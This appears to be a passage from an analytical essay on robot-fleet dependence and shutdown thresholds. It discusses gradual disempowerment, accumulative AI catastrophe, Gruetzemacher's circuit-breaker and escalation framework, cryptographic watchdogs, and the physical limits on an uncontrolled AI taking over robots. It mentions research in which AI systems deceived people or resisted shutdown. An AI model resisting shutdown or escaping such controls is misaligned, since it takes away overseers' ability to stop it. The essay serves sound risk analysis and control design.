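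Those numbers do not prove that Cruise should have grounded every car on 3 October, but its leaders had a less disruptive option that, as far as the published account shows, they did not discuss. They could have ordered that any car that hit a person stay where it was until a remote assistant had looked at the video. A false alarm would then have blocked one lane for a few minutes. Because the disruption would have been so small, a single case of dragging was more than enough evidence to justify the order.

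## When robots become too costly to switch off

The order that Cruise's leaders could have given would have done almost no harm. But if a city's groceries, medicines and hospital laundry all arrived by robot, stopping the robots might do more harm than the fault. Managers could then reasonably leave them running, even though every emergency stop and remote off switch still worked.

### How dependence raises the threshold

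It is worth stopping a fleet when

**probability of harm × size of harm > cost of stopping**

In a simpler form of the previous section's rule, stopping a robot is justified when the probability of harm multiplied by its size is greater than the loss from stopping. This version counts that loss even when the danger is real. If the harm would be 100 units and the loss from stopping would be 1, the probability of harm has to be above 1%. If the loss would be 50, the probability has to be above 50%. If the loss would be more than 100, stopping isn't justified even when the harm is certain. A higher threshold also delays the response, because staff might judge harm to be 1% likely after one odd report but need days of investigation to judge it 50% likely.

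Suppose a food warehouse sends out 100,000 orders a day (the figures here are invented). In its first year with robots, it still has enough trained pickers to handle 90,000 by hand, so each day with the robots off leaves 10,000 orders undelivered. Five years later, the robots and their off switch are the same, but the remaining pickers can handle only 20,000 orders. Each day with the robots off now leaves 80,000 undelivered, eight times as many. If a 1% probability of harm justified switching them off in the first year, it would now take a probability of 8%.

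Part of the loss comes from fading skills. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation leaves people to take over in the most difficult situations but deprives them of the daily practice that would prepare them. A warehouse may still employ 40 people who could once run it by hand, so its staff list would not show that their skills have faded.

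Spare capacity can also disappear when a company designs a building for robots. Ocado's storage grids at Andover had no access for people, so trained pickers could not have replaced the robots there.

Other services then adapt to the robots. A hospital that receives supplies every hour may turn its storeroom into a ward, cutting its stock from two days of supplies to four hours. A one-day stop that would once have barely affected it would now leave it without supplies for most of the day. The warehouse manager may not know that the storeroom is gone, and so may badly underestimate the harm a stop would do.

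The threshold for switching off a fleet rises when the losses from stopping it grow faster than the harm it does, which happens mainly when people lose their alternatives to the robots. Growth alone does not raise the threshold, since a fleet twice as large may do twice as much harm and also cause twice the losses when stopped.

### Gradual disempowerment

A whole society could lose its alternatives in a similar way. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system planning it. Their argument has six steps:

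1. These systems serve human interests fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them that way deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems need human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces that work and thought, people lose both kinds of influence.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
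5. The systems affect one another, so a company that grows rich through AI can use its money to change the law.
6. People may eventually be unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps even to feed themselves.

The unintended influence in the second step is easy to overlook because nobody has seen an economy without it. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of economic output, and labour's share of income has stayed at around 60% for over a century. Companies therefore need people as customers and workers. Governments need them as taxpayers, which gives them a reason to educate people and listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to one funded by oil revenue, which depends less on its citizens.

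Competition makes this hard to resist. A warehouse that keeps enough pickers to take over from its robots pays people who are idle on most days, so a rival that dismisses its pickers can charge less. Protecting people in one area can also weaken them in another. For example, government support for citizens who have lost their jobs makes them more dependent on a government that now needs them less.

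Robots are essential to only some of this, since software alone can replace office workers, write songs and advise ministers. Kulveit and colleagues write mostly about such cognitive work, but their example of a cup of coffee depends on farmers, logistics workers and baristas. Pay for labour cannot fall towards zero while the economy still needs people for physical work, so their argument requires capable robots, which they hardly discuss.

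The argument's most direct mention of robots concerns the security forces. Soldiers and police officers can refuse an order, and a government that mistreats the population they come from risks losing their support. Autonomous military units would remove much of that restraint. Surveillance software could also weaken it by helping a government prevent protests, but people or machines would still have to use force.

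*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise treats gradual loss of control as the unintended combined effect of many AI systems. In its main example, people lose their jobs to AI and can no longer afford basic necessities. Switching off any one machine would not prevent that.

### Accumulative and decisive catastrophe

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. A decisive catastrophe is a single abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system taking over the world's resources to make paperclips. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a trigger brings it down. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a slow process, but one that doesn't need a trigger.

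Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative case with a thought experiment set in 2040. Convincing fakes have made public debate almost impossible, surveillance has destroyed trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Criminals hack household devices such as fridges and mirrors and use them in attacks. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, distrust keeps countries from responding together, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

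| Step | Role of robots |
|---|---|
| AI replaces office work and decisions (Kulveit and colleagues) | None |
| Pay for labour falls towards zero (Kulveit and colleagues) | Essential for physical jobs |
| The state no longer needs human soldiers and police (Kulveit and colleagues) | Essential for the use of force |
| Fakes and surveillance destroy trust (Kasirzadeh) | None |
| Attackers use household devices and black out the grid (Kasirzadeh) | None, although hijacked robots could take part |
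| A superintelligent system takes over resources (Kasirzadeh's decisive case) | Probably essential, unless people do the physical work for it |

Robots could still make the 2040 collapse worse by stopping. A long blackout would drain their batteries, and a society that relied on them for deliveries and care would lose both when it most needed them.

One objection is that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more closely connected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption can spread quickly, but supply chains largely recovered, so it is weak evidence that disruption can become irreversible. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting disruptions. Kasirzadeh thinks this complexity makes her account more realistic, and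 she calls for monitoring and simulations to test it. But she does not say where the critical thresholds lie, so nobody can yet use the theory to tell how close a society is to collapse.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both accounts for including only feedback that makes matters worse, even though people also organise, protest and change the rules. Robotaxis provide some evidence for this, since California barred Waymo from its freeways and China stopped issuing permits after the Wuhan failure. However, both governments acted while few people depended on driverless cars, so stopping them still caused little disruption. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance but expect competition to defeat it. Jedlička still thinks conflict over the expected arrival of powerful AI could itself cause major disruption.

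### Circuit breakers and escalation

Gruetzemacher calls this slow dependence "slow capture" and includes it among the emergencies his framework is meant to manage. He classes it as accidental loss of control, along with cases in which many AI systems interact faster than people can supervise them. This differs from adversarial loss of control, in which an AI system intentionally works against the people trying to control it.

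For accidental cases, he recommends circuit breakers, automatic cut-offs that people set up in advance and can reset quickly. Stock exchanges use them to halt trading when prices fall too fast. For adversarial cases, he recommends graduated escalation instead, in which officials authorise increasingly severe measures and keep each one in place until they confirm that the threat is gone.

He sorts both kinds of response into three classes by severity.

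| Class | Limit | Accidental | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Little or no effect beyond one facility | Automatic kill switches and human checkpoints | Closer monitoring and isolation of the system |
| 1 | Significant restrictions on critical infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators | Cutting off networks and computing power |
| 2 | Widespread shutdown of critical infrastructure | Shutdowns across several countries | Shutting down power and production |

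Gruetzemacher thinks an uncontrolled AI system would need five kinds of infrastructure to operate worldwide: robots, data centres, networks, production and power. He puts disabling or recalling robots in Class 1. He ranks the five roughly by the damage that shutting them down would cause, with robots above networks. This ranking is doubtful today, since a network shutdown would stop card payments and hospital systems as well as any robot that needs a connection.

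Slow capture fits the framework poorly. A circuit breaker trips only on a sudden change, and dependence that grows over ten years may never cause one. If the breaker tripped, it would also cut off a service people could no longer do without.

The rule for moving to a higher class can also lead officials to act too late. Gruetzemacher suggests that Class 1 or 2 becomes justified once the damage from an incident exceeds roughly what the containment itself would cause. But containment cannot undo past damage, so officials should compare the damage it would cause with the damage it can still prevent. Suppose an incident has done 10 units of damage, the total doubles every day, and containment would cause another 50. If officials act at once, the total damage is 60. If they wait until the incident's damage passes 50, they will act three days later, when it has reached 80, and the total will be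 130.

The evidence for the framework is limited. Gruetzemacher cites research in which AI systems deceived people or resisted shutdown, and he supports circuit breakers by analogy with financial markets, power grids and nuclear reactors. He does not test the three classes in an exercise or simulation. He acknowledges that the boundaries between them are vague and that he leaves out how to detect an incident or tell an accidental one from an adversarial one. The last omission is serious because the right response depends on the cause. If a fleet ignores a stop command, the cause could be a broken radio link, a hacker or the controlling software, and resetting a circuit breaker would be safe only in some of those cases.

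One proposal in the framework applies directly to robots. Their hardware would need regular cryptographic authorisation from a system under human control, and no software could override this. It would work like a watchdog timer that only the holder of a secret key can restart, and the length of the countdown involves the same compromise. Robots that people depend on need a long countdown, perhaps a week, so that a failed server does not stop them. An uncontrolled robot could also run for that week, so dependence weakens this safeguard too.

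### Physical limits on a robot catastrophe

An AI system that took over the physical economy by force would need many capable robots. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, 9% more than the year before. Most stand in one place and run on mains power, so people can stop them by cutting the electricity.

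Humanoids could move around and use human tools, but very few exist so far. LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), which reproduces another release from the federation, puts sales of full-size humanoids at about 7,000 in 2025. Most current applications are specialised and often need a person to operate the robot remotely. According to The Business Times' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026), many of these robots went to research institutions or companies that use them to collect training data, and carmakers are testing fewer than 100 per plant. The count excludes military humanoids, which would matter most to the argument about soldiers and police.

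| | 2025 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots installed | Over 600,000 | 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029 |
| Professional service robots shipped | Almost 250,000 | – |
| Full-size humanoids sold | About 7,000 | 90,000 in 2026 and 1.2 million by 2030 |

The humanoid forecast comes from Bank of America, which may count humanoid robots differently. It implies almost 13 times as many in 2026 as in 2025, so it deserves some caution.

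A mobile fleet needs recharging within hours. If a humanoid runs for two hours on a charge (an illustrative figure), people who control the building's electricity can cut power to the chargers and wait for the robot to run down. A robot that changes its own battery can work without a break, but someone or something still has to supply charged batteries.

Repairs limit the fleet over a longer period. If robots break down at random and nobody repairs them, then

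**share still working = e^(−hours worked ÷ average hours between breakdowns)**

Suppose the robots in a fleet work for 1,000 hours on average before breaking down. After 30 days of continuous work, 49% of them would still be running, and after 90 days only 12%. Robots could repair one another until they ran out of spare parts. To make more parts, they would need mines, factories for motors and computer chips, and transport between them, nearly all of which depend on human workers.

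Taking over many robots at once is harder when they come from different manufacturers, because an attack on one company's software may not work on another's. Chinese manufacturers supplied 55% of the industrial robots installed in China in 2025, down from 57% in 2024. That share covers many companies, so it is a poor guide to how many robots one fault could affect. It is more useful for judging whether a single government could compel manufacturers to disable their robots.

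Some of these limits are weakening. Fleets are growing, and humanoid fleets may soon grow very quickly. Better reliability would also keep an uncontrolled fleet running longer. If the robots in the repair example lasted 10,000 hours instead of 1,000, 81% would still be running after 90 days. For now, though, maintenance costs remain high, according to LiveNews.co.nz, and a fleet that often needs human operators is still easy to stop. The protection from having many manufacturers could disappear, even without mergers, if they all used the same AI model to control their robots.

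Small fleets, short battery life and scarce spare parts make a worldwide takeover by robots unlikely in the near future, but they do little to prevent dependence. A fleet that is tiny by world standards can still matter a great deal in one city, as about 1,000 Waymo cars did in San Francisco. Short battery life and scarce parts even make dependence more dangerous, because they make the robots people rely on more likely to fail.

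### Keeping the cost of stopping low

Gruetzemacher argues that decision-makers will be more willing to order a shutdown if society can survive it, and he puts food, medicines and power first. The same reasoning applies to a single warehouse. If a manager halves the cost of stopping, a stop is justified at half the probability of harm.

The most direct remedy is to retain some manual capacity, even if it covers only part of the work. Suppose medicines, baby food and meals for people who cannot leave home account for a tenth of the warehouse's orders but 60% of the harm caused by a stop. If the warehouse keeps enough trained pickers for those orders, the harm from stopping falls from 50 to 20, and a 20% probability of harm from the robots is enough to justify switching them off. The pickers should regularly do the work by hand so that they are able to take over when needed. The warehouse also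 needs aisles that people can enter.

A company that pays for this when its competitors don't is at a disadvantage, so a regulator may have to require it of all of them. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more value such rules sacrifice, the stronger the incentive to evade them. They expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, and think these limits would need international coordination to work well.

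Shutdown drills show how much loss a stop would cause. Suppose failing to stop a dangerous incident would cause a loss of 100. If managers believe a stop would cause a loss of 50 and a drill shows that it would be 10, they can act when the probability of such an incident is 10% instead of 50%. After the San Francisco blackout, Philip Koopman said that Waymo should hold mock disaster drills at its testing facilities and invite city officials, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Those drills would test the cars and the staff, but a drill on a closed course cannot reveal that a hospital has given up its storeroom. An operator can find that out only by stopping part of the real service on a normal working day, after warning everyone who might depend on it. Even then, a four-hour drill reveals little about the effects of a week-long stop.

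A regulator could also cap the share of a service that any one fleet provides. Suppose every delivery fleet in a city can handle 10% more than its usual load. If a fleet with 30% of the city's deliveries stops, the others can take over 7 percentage points, leaving 23% undelivered. If a fleet with 90% stops, 89% remain undelivered. However, a cap prevents companies from growing large enough to reach the lowest costs, and a small town may have room for only one fleet. The cap also fails if all the fleets share a charging network or a mobile operator.

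An operator that buys robots from different suppliers could stop one type and keep the others running. Airlines could cope with the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX more easily because they had other aircraft. But a warehouse with two types of robot needs two stocks of parts and two sets of trained technicians, and it has to handle a wider range of faults. The robots also have to be able to do each other's work. If one type carries only frozen food and the other only dry goods, neither can take over when the other is stopped.

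Many American companies rent their transport robots instead of buying them, so the service might stop if the supplier goes bankrupt. An operator can reduce this risk by getting the right to keep running the robots without the supplier, including access to the software and spare parts. It should also check that its suppliers do not all use the same AI model.
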